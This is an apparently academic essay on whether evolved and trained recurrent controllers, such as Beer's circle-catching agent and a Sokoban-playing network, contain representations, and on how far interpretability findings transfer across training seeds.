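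The claim about different stimuli is weaker evidence against representation. A state that represented "circle" should follow from many stimuli, because circles appear at many heights and positions. The claim would count against representation only if circles and diamonds led to the same state when the agent had to treat them differently. Beer draws a more modest conclusion from it, that predicting the agent's behaviour also requires knowing the state of its body and environment.

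Beer concludes that nothing in the network stands for width or for the decision, because the interneurons become active several times in both circle and diamond trials, in different contexts. This rules out a single neuron that detects circles, but a pattern across several neurons that represents width or the decision is harder to rule out. Bullock (2003) asked whether Beer's analysis would have identified representations if the agent had contained them, or whether that would take new techniques. Marstaller and colleagues note that it is generally hard to determine which features of the world such an agent represents, and in which units.

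A more direct test would be to fit a probe for width to the states of all 14 neurons over many starting positions, then push the network's state along the probe's direction while a circle falls. The probe would almost certainly find some information about width, since the sensory neurons respond to the rays an object covers, and a wide object covers more rays than a narrow one in the same place. Beer's denial therefore makes sense only for the stronger senses of representation, which only the push would test.

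Beer does not treat the agent's mistakes as misrepresentation. He compares catching a circle to juggling, where a mistimed toss can destroy the pattern without the juggler having a false belief about the balls. He also argues that causing a particular mistake by disturbing a neuron shows at most that the neuron has a dynamical role. By that standard, his own experiment, in which he cut the connection between two interneurons, is not evidence of what either of them represents.

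He accepts that there is some truth in the objection that the task hardly calls for representation because the object is always in view. He says he would change his mind if researchers could reliably find internal configurations that make sense as descriptions of the agent's goals or surroundings, because "representation" would then be the right word for them.

### Clark's reply

Clark admires the analysis but doubts that it extends to agents that know more. His main example is a person who makes a mistake and knows it. In one case, someone reads the "do not flush" sign on a broken toilet, understands it, and flushes anyway. In another, a child playing the circle task as a video game makes a move, realises at once that it is wrong, but can't stop it.

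In both cases, habit acts on the hand directly, while the sign acts on it through what the person believes. Beer treats neural, bodily and environmental factors alike, describing them in one mathematical language and even combining them in a single plot. Clark agrees that such a framework is necessary because all these factors interact. But an account that only lists the forces on the hand could predict the flush perfectly and still leave out that the person knew not to flush. One way to include this is to say that one of the influences on the hand represented the goal of not flushing, and that this influence was real even though it was outweighed.

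Clark wants to preserve the difference between factors that affect action directly and factors that affect it by changing what the agent thinks, judges or remembers. He isn't claiming that neurons are special. A person can keep track of a number on their fingers or on paper, and their hand may still do the wrong thing. His objection therefore holds even where the environment stores part of an agent's memory, as in the previous section.

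This difference also gives misrepresentation a clear meaning. The child can move wrongly despite judging the shape correctly, or because it judged the shape wrongly. Beer's agent has only its movements, so nobody can separate a wrong judgement from a wrong move. Beer writes that the network does not "know" the difference between circles and diamonds, and that this difference arises only when the network interacts with its body and world. Researchers found no internal states that code for shape in Beer's agent, but Clark suspects that they would find some in an agent that does know the difference.

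A researcher could test that suspicion by giving an agent a second output, such as a lamp that should light up for diamonds, and making its motors slow enough that it sometimes catches a diamond while the lamp is on. If changing one part of the hidden state switched the lamp off and later altered the agent's corrections, that part would be a good candidate for a judgement separate from the movement.

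The equations for such an agent would contain the lamp and the motors as separate variables, so dynamical mathematics can preserve Clark's distinction. An analyst loses it by treating all the variables as interchangeable. Clark also accepts the finding about Beer's own agent, which he says uses the same neural resource for judgement and action, but he disputes how far the conclusion extends.

In *Mind/body problems?*, de Pinedo and Noble accept that the agent has no internal representations but want to keep words such as "knowledge" and "meaning", treating knowledge as a feature of the agent and its environment together. They point out that Beer himself has to call his agent a circle catcher, and that someone who had only the differential equations might never work out that the agent's complex dynamics serve to catch circles. This is a good reason to keep descriptions of the whole agent.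 It is less clear how their view handles the toilet example, where the person's interaction with the world is the wrong one. The knowledge would have to show up in some other interaction, such as what the person would say if asked.

### Two analyses of one agent

Beer and Paul Williams later studied a task in which an agent watches two objects of different sizes fall, one after the other. The agent should catch the second object only if it is smaller than the first. The correct response to the second object therefore depends on the first object's size, so something has to carry information about that size after the first object has gone.

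An agent can store information about the world outside its network. Beer reports that evolution produced both largely disembodied strategies and strongly embodied ones. An embodied agent could, for example, store an object's size in its own position by moving to a different place for each size.

Beer and Williams (2015) analysed a set of these agents with two kinds of mathematics, and *Static-Dynamic Hybridity in Dynamical Models of Cognition* (Weinberger and Allen, 2022) describes how the two fit together. The first analysis measures, at each moment, the mutual information between a neuron's state and an object's size, which is how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the size across many trials. With four equally likely sizes, the uncertainty is 2 bits. A neuron whose state is high for the two larger sizes and low for the two smaller ones carries 1 bit of information about size.

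That total can hide changes in what the neuron carries. A research project at Indiana University, summarised on Grantome, set out to measure gains and losses separately. If F is the size and V(t) is the neuron's state at time t, then

gain = I(F ; V(t) | V(t−1)),  loss = I(F ; V(t−1) | V(t))

The gain is the information that the neuron's present state adds to what its previous state provided, and the loss is the information that the previous state provided but the present one does not. The change in total information equals the gain minus the loss. For example, if the four sizes are numbered 1 to 4, the neuron might first separate 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, then separate the odd sizes from the even ones. It carries 1 bit both times, but it has gained one bit and lost another.

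Beer and Williams used this kind of analysis to trace information about the first object's size through the network and find where it was when the first stage ended. During the second stage, one neuron came to carry the information the agent needs about which object is larger.

The dynamical analysis finds where the network would settle if the sensory input at each moment were held constant. Early in the second object's fall, the network's state heads towards a single attractor in every trial. Later, after a bifurcation, there are two attractors, and the trials divide into those that end in a catch and those that end in avoidance. The attractors keep moving as the object falls and the agent responds, so the agent's own behaviour helps to change where the network's state is heading.

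This division connects the two analyses, because the neuron carries the most information about relative size roughly when the paths for catching and avoiding are furthest apart. This makes sense geometrically, since the two kinds of trial are easier to distinguish when their outputs don't overlap. If a neuron's output lies between 0.1 and 0.3 in every trial that leads to a catch and between 0.7 and 0.9 in every other trial, the output is enough to identify which trials lead to a catch. If the outputs of both groups are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, they provide no information about whether a trial leads to a catch.

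Weinberger and Allen stress that neither the dynamical nor the informational description is simply the other with details left out. A single trial has a path through the state space, but mutual information is defined only across many trials, and its value depends on which ones the researcher includes. The dynamical analysis explains why the paths separate, and the information analysis identifies what the separation carries information about. According to *Counting with Cilia*, Beer and Williams conclude that the two analyses are mathematical languages whose descriptions are often consistent and complementary.

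To succeed at this task, an agent must contain a stand-in for the first object's size, in its network or its body, which the circle catcher's task does not require. The information analysis can find states that carry the size, but showing that the agent uses one of them would require an intervention, such as copying a neuron's value from a trial with a large first object into a trial with a small one.

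### Do dynamical models explain or only describe?

Some philosophers doubt that differential equations explain behaviour at all. Their usual example is a 1985 model of what happens when people wag both index fingers in rhythm. If φ is the phase difference between the fingers, the model is

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where b/a falls as the fingers move faster. Moving together (φ = 0) is always stable. Near the alternating pattern (φ = 180°), a small deviation δ changes at the rate (a − 4b)δ, so this pattern is stable only while b/a is above 0.25. The model correctly predicts that people who speed up will switch from alternating to moving together. It also predicts that they won't switch back when they slow down.

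Every term in the equation, however, describes the fingers' observable motion, and none refers to nerves or muscles. This raises what Zednik calls the mere description worry. Defenders reply that the model also predicts what happens if someone knocks a finger out of rhythm, so it covers more than the movements already observed. Critics answer that the model still does not explain why the equation holds, or when it would stop holding.

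The worry applies much less to Beer's account. Its variables describe the parts that produce the behaviour, and it also uses single interneurons to explain why the network has the velocity map it has. It could therefore predict what would happen when Beer cut a connection. The finger equation has no term for a connection, so it can't predict the effect of cutting one. This difference in which changes the models cover matters more than whether their equations are dynamical.

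In *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, Beer agrees that the idea of a dynamical system alone is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything. Finite-state machines and Turing machines are dynamical systems too. Brancazio and Meyer think one use of models like Beer's is to correct mistaken ideas about what produces a behaviour, in cases where people had expected internal representations.

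A related dispute concerns the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weighted arms spin with the engine, rise as it speeds up, and partly close the steam valve. Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that cognition might work in a similar way, without representations. The arms and the engine influence each other continuously, he wrote, so there are no separate steps in which one representation turns into another. William Bechtel replied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed.

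At a steady speed ω, the governor's arms settle at an angle θ with cos θ = g/(l n²ω²), where g is the strength of gravity, l the length of the arms and n a constant of the machine. The angle carries information about the speed, which the valve uses. But the engine is connected to the arms the whole time, so the angle doesn't stand in for anything absent. Van Gelder and Bechtel can both accept the equation and still disagree about whether to call the angle a representation.

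Weinberger and Allen object to van Gelder's reasoning. His equation for the arms treats the engine's speed as a constant, although the governor exists to regulate that speed. A second equation then lets the speed change. So even this standard example of seamless interaction depends on choosing what to hold constant, as do the frozen-input maps in earlier sections. Smooth equations therefore do not prove that a system has no separable parts or steps. Weinberger and Allen are equally wary of inferring a real division in the system from a convenient one in the model.

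They apply this to the food-learning circuit of Phattanasri and colleagues, who mapped its flow and then recorded its state at the end of each smell and each reinforcement. These states formed clusters, which became the states of a finite-state machine with one cycle for each environment. Phattanasri and colleagues wrote that this machine merely summarises the circuit's normal operation, but also that the circuit works by implementing it.

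Weinberger and Allen think both statements can be true. The maps for constant inputs already contain separate attractors, so the machine's states are not arbitrary slices of a continuous process, and its description of how the circuit moves between attractors can be right or wrong. This seems correct for the inputs the circuit normally receives. A very short smell might leave the state between clusters, where the flow would describe the circuit better than the machine could.

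### A network that stores its future moves

The Sokoban network's path channels carry information about moves up to about 50 steps ahead, and overwriting them usually changes the next move. The board does not show future moves, so the channels stand in for something absent. They also meet Beer's condition, because a person can read the channels' activity at a square as "this box will go right from here", and that activity helps cause the push.

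The channels combine an instruction with assumptions about where boxes can go. A plan matches the move it is about because it causes that move. An alarm clock's setting matches the time it rings for the same reason, and most people would call the setting an instruction. But a route on a Sokoban board also depends on facts about the world, such as where the walls are, because a box can't go through a wall. Whether this combination "represents the world" is a disagreement about words, so settling it doesn't require another experiment.

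When a route runs into a wall, the network's later updates remove it, so whether the route is an error doesn't depend only on an observer's judgment. It is less clear whether an early route is a false representation or an untested candidate. Activity that marked a route as accepted would settle this, but the known signals don't distinguish acceptance from the strength of the route itself.

Experimenters can put the network into a simple version of Clark's situation by overwriting the channels for the next action. This changes the agent's move almost every time, without directly editing the route in the path channels, so the plan and the action differ for that step. Nothing found so far indicates that the network registers this mismatch as a mistake, which Clark's example requires.

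### A network that solves its task by scanning

The circle-catching agent can always see the object, but only at its current position. Because the network responds slowly, its state still depends on the object's earlier positions, and the agent needs this lag to tell the shapes apart. One person might say that the state represents the object's recent path, and another that the network is merely slow. Both would predict the same movements from the same equations, so this disagreement is also about words.

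Whether the network represents width can be tested. If it does, pushing its state in one consistent direction should make the agent treat a circle as a wider object, whichever scan it is in. If the direction that has this effect changes with the object's position and the stage of the scan, Beer's description fits better. His shape-swapping experiments suggest that his description is the better fit. A stored classification of "circle" should persist after a diamond replaces the circle, but the agent's commitment to catching came and went until the last reversal.

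The agent that Fitzpatrick evolved for the same task might give a different result. It is sensitive to disturbance only for a limited period, which is closer to what we would expect if it stored a decision. Whether the two sensitive interneurons store that decision afterwards or only pass it on would still have to be tested.

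## Whether an explanation of one controller holds for others

Beer and Fitzpatrick each analysed an agent with the same body, task and network design, but only Fitzpatrick's had something close to a moment of decision. The two agents came from separate evolutionary searches, and every search or training run starts from random numbers, called its seed. An explanation of one network may be wrong about another that differs only in its seed.

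### Why equal scores allow different networks

A training score covers only a network's outputs, and often only at certain moments. Suppose a network has two hidden values (p, q), starts at (1, 0), and gets a perfect score if it is at (0, 1) two steps later. All three of these update rules succeed:

| New (p, q) | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, p + q) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | stays there |
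| (p − q, p) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | repeats every six steps |
| (0, 2p + 0.5q) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | fades to zero |

In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 10,000 two-neuron networks on a continuous-time version of this task and found the same three kinds of solution: a fixed point, a cycle and a transient. The initial weights largely determined which kind a network reached. Some solutions formed a continuous family, while others were isolated, so any gradual change of weights from one to another ruined performance along the way.

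Networks can also remember a value over a delay in different ways. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied a linear network that receives a number as a brief pulse and must output it after a delay τ. The network can hold the number along a single direction in which activity barely fades, or pass it along a chain of N directions that amplifies it on the way, so that it reaches the output at the end of the delay. The single direction needs the smallest weights, while the chain needs larger weights but little total activity, about πτ/N.

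Gradient descent from small initial weights produces the network that stores its memory along a single direction, although the task doesn't require it. A search for slow points would find the memory in that network but miss it in the chain. The networks that used the least activity were also the most sensitive to noise. A designer who penalises large weights or activity, or requires robustness to noise, therefore influences which kind of memory a researcher later finds.

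### Four kinds of sameness

Two networks have the same behaviour if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They have the same dynamics if their hidden states move in the same pattern, for example along the same routes between eight stable points. They have the same geometry if their hidden states for matching inputs form the same shape, apart from a linear change such as a rotation. They are the same unit by unit if one network's units can be renumbered so that each has the same role as the unit with that number in the other network.

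An explanation of one network holds for another only if the two are the same at the level it describes. For example, "interneuron 12 switches off interneuron 9" applies only to networks with a matching pair of units, while "two stable states store which food is edible" applies to any network with matching dynamics.

Researchers often compare the geometry of two networks' hidden states with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the method Li and colleagues used to relate hidden states to routes. Both networks receive the same inputs, and their hidden states x and y are recorded. CCA finds the weights u and v that maximise the correlation between u · x and v · y, then finds further pairs of weights whose projections are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The average correlation across pairs measures the similarity. A common version, SVCCA, first drops the smallest principal components of each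 network's hidden states, typically keeping about 95 per cent of the variance.

This comparison ignores which units carry the activity, because u and v can combine them freely. It also ignores how the activity changes over time, since shuffling the time steps of both recordings in the same way leaves the result unchanged. SVCCA also drops small components, which in an oblique network may be the ones that produce the output.

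An untrained network can also correlate highly with a trained one. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) compared a trained tanh network with two untrained networks and a trained network that had a different activation function. Both untrained networks matched the tanh network better than the other trained network did.

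Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) compares how the states move. It represents each recording in a space with more dimensions, then fits a matrix that predicts the next state from the current one. If the two matrices are A and B, the distance between the networks is

d = min over C of ‖A − C B C⁻¹‖

where C is any rotation or reflection, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. C allows for networks that make the same movement along different directions. Since C can be a reflection, clockwise and anticlockwise rotation at the same speed have a distance of zero.

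The DSA distance is also a poor guide to differences in memory. In one dimension, the distance d between a system that multiplies its state by 0.99 at each step and one that multiplies it by 0.90 is 0.09, the same as for 0.59 and 0.50. But memories last 99.5 and 9.5 steps in the first pair, and 1.9 and 1.4 steps in the second. DSA also leaves out the readout, so networks whose states move identically can still choose different actions. *Beyond DSA* (2026) proposes comparing systems by conjugacy, a reversible change of coordinates that turns one system's paths into the other's. If that change only has to be continuous, the systems with 0.99 and 0.90 count as the same, because both states decay to zero.

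Both methods can give wrong results on recordings from a closed loop, because the recordings from two controllers can match exactly even if only one of the controllers can store a bit on its own, as in the example of the unit with the lamp.

### Evidence for shared solutions

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They used 30 seeds for each combination of four recurrent designs, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty. Two of the tasks, three-bit memory and sine waves, came from Sussillo and Barak. In the third, the network had to add up whichever of two noisy inputs a context signal indicated.

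For the three-bit memory task, the researchers drew a graph for each network, with fixed points as nodes and arrows showing how often a state that started near one point ended at another. These graphs were very similar across network designs, although the geometry of the network states differed systematically. In the sine-wave task, each frequency had one slightly unstable fixed point, as in Sussillo and Barak's network. In the adding task, the networks approximated a line of fixed points, but vanilla RNNs accumulated the input along one direction, while gated networks used many. Disabling one direction would therefore probably do more harm in a vanilla RNN than in a gated network such as a GRU.

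The agreement is somewhat weaker than it looks, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded memory networks with an unusual number of fixed points. These were under 10 per cent of the total, but they were also the likeliest exceptions. (The closed loops that Li and colleagues found across several designs are weaker evidence still, since repeated episodes alone can produce them.)

Ordinary training may also be responsible for much of the agreement between networks. The method in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalises a new network if a linear model can predict its activity from that of earlier networks. Ordinary training on classic tasks commonly produces fixed points, but networks trained with this penalty solved the tasks without relying on fixed points or slow surfaces. They instead kept information in constantly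 changing activity, and sometimes did better than ordinary networks on difficult inputs outside the training range.

### The Sokoban network from four more seeds

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for path channels and plan extension kernels in four more networks with the same design. A program measured how well each channel predicted future moves, using the AUC, which is the probability that a channel is more active where a given move will happen than where it won't. It labelled channels whose AUC exceeded 0.95. To count as long-term, a channel also had to predict a move 50 steps away better than it predicted the next move.

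On the original network, the program found three of the four local next-action channels and all four pooled ones. It was less accurate on box and agent channels, with an F1 score of 73.7 per cent. The F1 score falls both when the program misses channels and when it labels the wrong ones. The program labelled 38 channels as box or agent channels in the original network and 28 to 36 in each new one. All five networks had short-term and long-term channels, though one had only two long-term channels and the others had five each.

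The averaged kernels in the new networks also extended routes forwards and backwards, and most networks showed competition between directions. This is good evidence that the same kind of plan recurs, but weaker evidence that it works the same way, because the replication reports no interventions and averages can hide kernels that don't fit. Four seeds is also a small sample. If the explanation failed for half of all seeds, all four new ones would still fit it about 6 per cent of the time.

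All five networks have the same convolutional design, and Taufeeque and colleagues warn that a transformer or an ordinary LSTM might learn a different algorithm. In the original network, the explanation holds across most of training. The competition between directions had appeared by 19 million of the 2 billion training steps and only grew stronger afterwards.

### Evidence for varied solutions

Turner and colleagues also trained 400 vanilla RNNs, with 20 to 50 units, on each of three harder tasks. In one, the network receives two pulses, Ready and Set, and must respond after a delay from Set equal to the time between the pulses. In some networks, the state followed the same path before and after Set. Ready started the state along this path towards the response, and Set moved it back to an earlier point. If Set came late enough, these networks responded before receiving it. In another network,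 the state went round a cycle while the network waited for Set, which then moved the state to a separate region.

Of the 400 networks, 93 per cent used one of four kinds of solution. The kind of solution also depended on the architecture, since the most common kind among GRUs never appeared in the vanilla networks.

In a second task, networks had to compare the sizes of two pulses separated by a delay. Some networks stored the first pulse near slow points and others on limit cycles. Both kinds did well in training, but the output of a network that used limit cycles oscillated when the pulses were larger and the delays longer.

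Turner and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the 2019 results because the earlier tasks required an informative output at every step, while theirs required one only at the end. When they trained networks on the 2019 adding task, the networks differed only in degree. If they are right, many controllers should vary a lot. A T-maze agent acts at every step, but its cue matters only at the junction, so training does not determine how it stores the cue in the corridor.

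Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied why networks trained from different seeds differ. They trained 3,400 vanilla RNNs on four tasks: bit memory, sine waves, delayed comparison, and tracking a position from speed and direction. All networks for a given task stopped training at about the same error. They measured differences in dynamics by the average DSA distance between networks, differences in weights by the distance remaining after the best renumbering of units, and differences in behaviour by the spread in error when delays or trials lasted twice as long as in training.

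| Change | Variety in dynamics | Variety in weights | Variety in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | falls | rises | falls |
| Stronger feature learning | falls | rises | rises |
| Larger network | falls | falls | falls |
| Penalty for sparse or low-rank weights | falls | falls | falls |

A harder task leaves fewer dynamics that can solve it, but it also moves the weights of separately trained networks further from their starting points, and so further from each other. Larger networks were more alike when Huang and colleagues held the strength of feature learning constant. Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's random initial responses. In standard training, larger networks often learn features more weakly, which can make their dynamics more varied.

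Similar errors do not prove that networks behave alike, since two networks can fail in opposite ways and have the same error.

Some parts of an explanation can also transfer better than others. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), the units for the theta rhythm stayed largely separate from the rest in every training run, but the way three other rhythms shared units varied between runs, as did the switching mechanism. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026) tested three seeds on each of three tasks and found that the recurrent couplings that could be safely removed differed between tasks and between trained networks. Lesion results from one network therefore don't reliably show what matters in another.

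### Walkers with a common pattern

*Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking* (Beer, Chiel and Gallagher, 1999) compared large populations of evolved circuits that, unlike the networks above, controlled a body. Each circuit had three, four or five neurons. The connections and other settings varied widely, but the ten best circuits of each size all divided into "dynamical modules", which could switch between several stable outputs. When one module switched, it destabilised the next, in a closed chain that produced the walking rhythm. In many circuits, the division into modules changed during a stride.

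Beer, Chiel and Gallagher explain this mixture by degeneracy at three stages: different settings can produce the same dynamics, different dynamics the same behaviour, and different behaviours the same score. They had to analyse the body to relate neural activity to walking. A general explanation can thus describe the pattern, a chain of switches, with the modules specified separately for each circuit. The module analysis covered only the best walkers, so it may not describe mediocre ones.

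### Agreement in training, disagreement afterwards

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, stronger feature learning made networks' dynamics more alike during training but their behaviour less alike on longer trials. They suspect overfitting is the cause. Two one-unit memories show how networks with matching dynamics can behave differently. The first has a self-weight of 8 and a bias of −4, as before, and the second has 10 and −5. With no input, both have two stable points and an unstable one between them. An input of +3 or −3 sets the bit in either network if it lasts long enough.

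An input of 1.5 switches the first unit on, because its lower resting value disappears when the input exceeds about 1.07. The second unit keeps its 0, because its lower resting value lasts until the input reaches about 1.81. Training with inputs of only 0 and ±3 could not reveal this difference. A fixed-point graph like those Maheswaranathan and colleagues made in 2019 could not reveal it either, because they set the memory task's pulses to zero.

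In a closed loop, small differences between controllers can produce such new inputs without any change to the environment.

### Reporting seeds, environments and failures

Researchers should report how many seeds they trained, how many learned the task, and how they chose the one they analysed. Beer chose his best agent, so his explanation describes an unusually successful one. Researchers should also settle the explanation and the rules for labelling units before they look at new seeds, because people can easily find a familiar pattern in a network once they have decided what to look for.

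The number of seeds limits what a replication can detect. If 7 per cent of networks use rare solutions, as in Turner and colleagues' timing task, a sample of five networks will include no rare solutions about 70 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent of the time for a sample of 50.

The report should also give the range of environments, including delay lengths, board sizes and noise levels, and identify which were outside training. It should present results from tests on replayed observations separately from results from tests in which the agent acts freely.

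Researchers should list the seeds that the explanation did not fit, as well as any networks that failed to train or that they excluded. A network's failure can be consistent with the explanation. For example, if activity also fades along long routes in retrained Sokoban networks, those networks should fail on very large boards too. A retrained network that solved those boards without any adjustment would need a different explanation.
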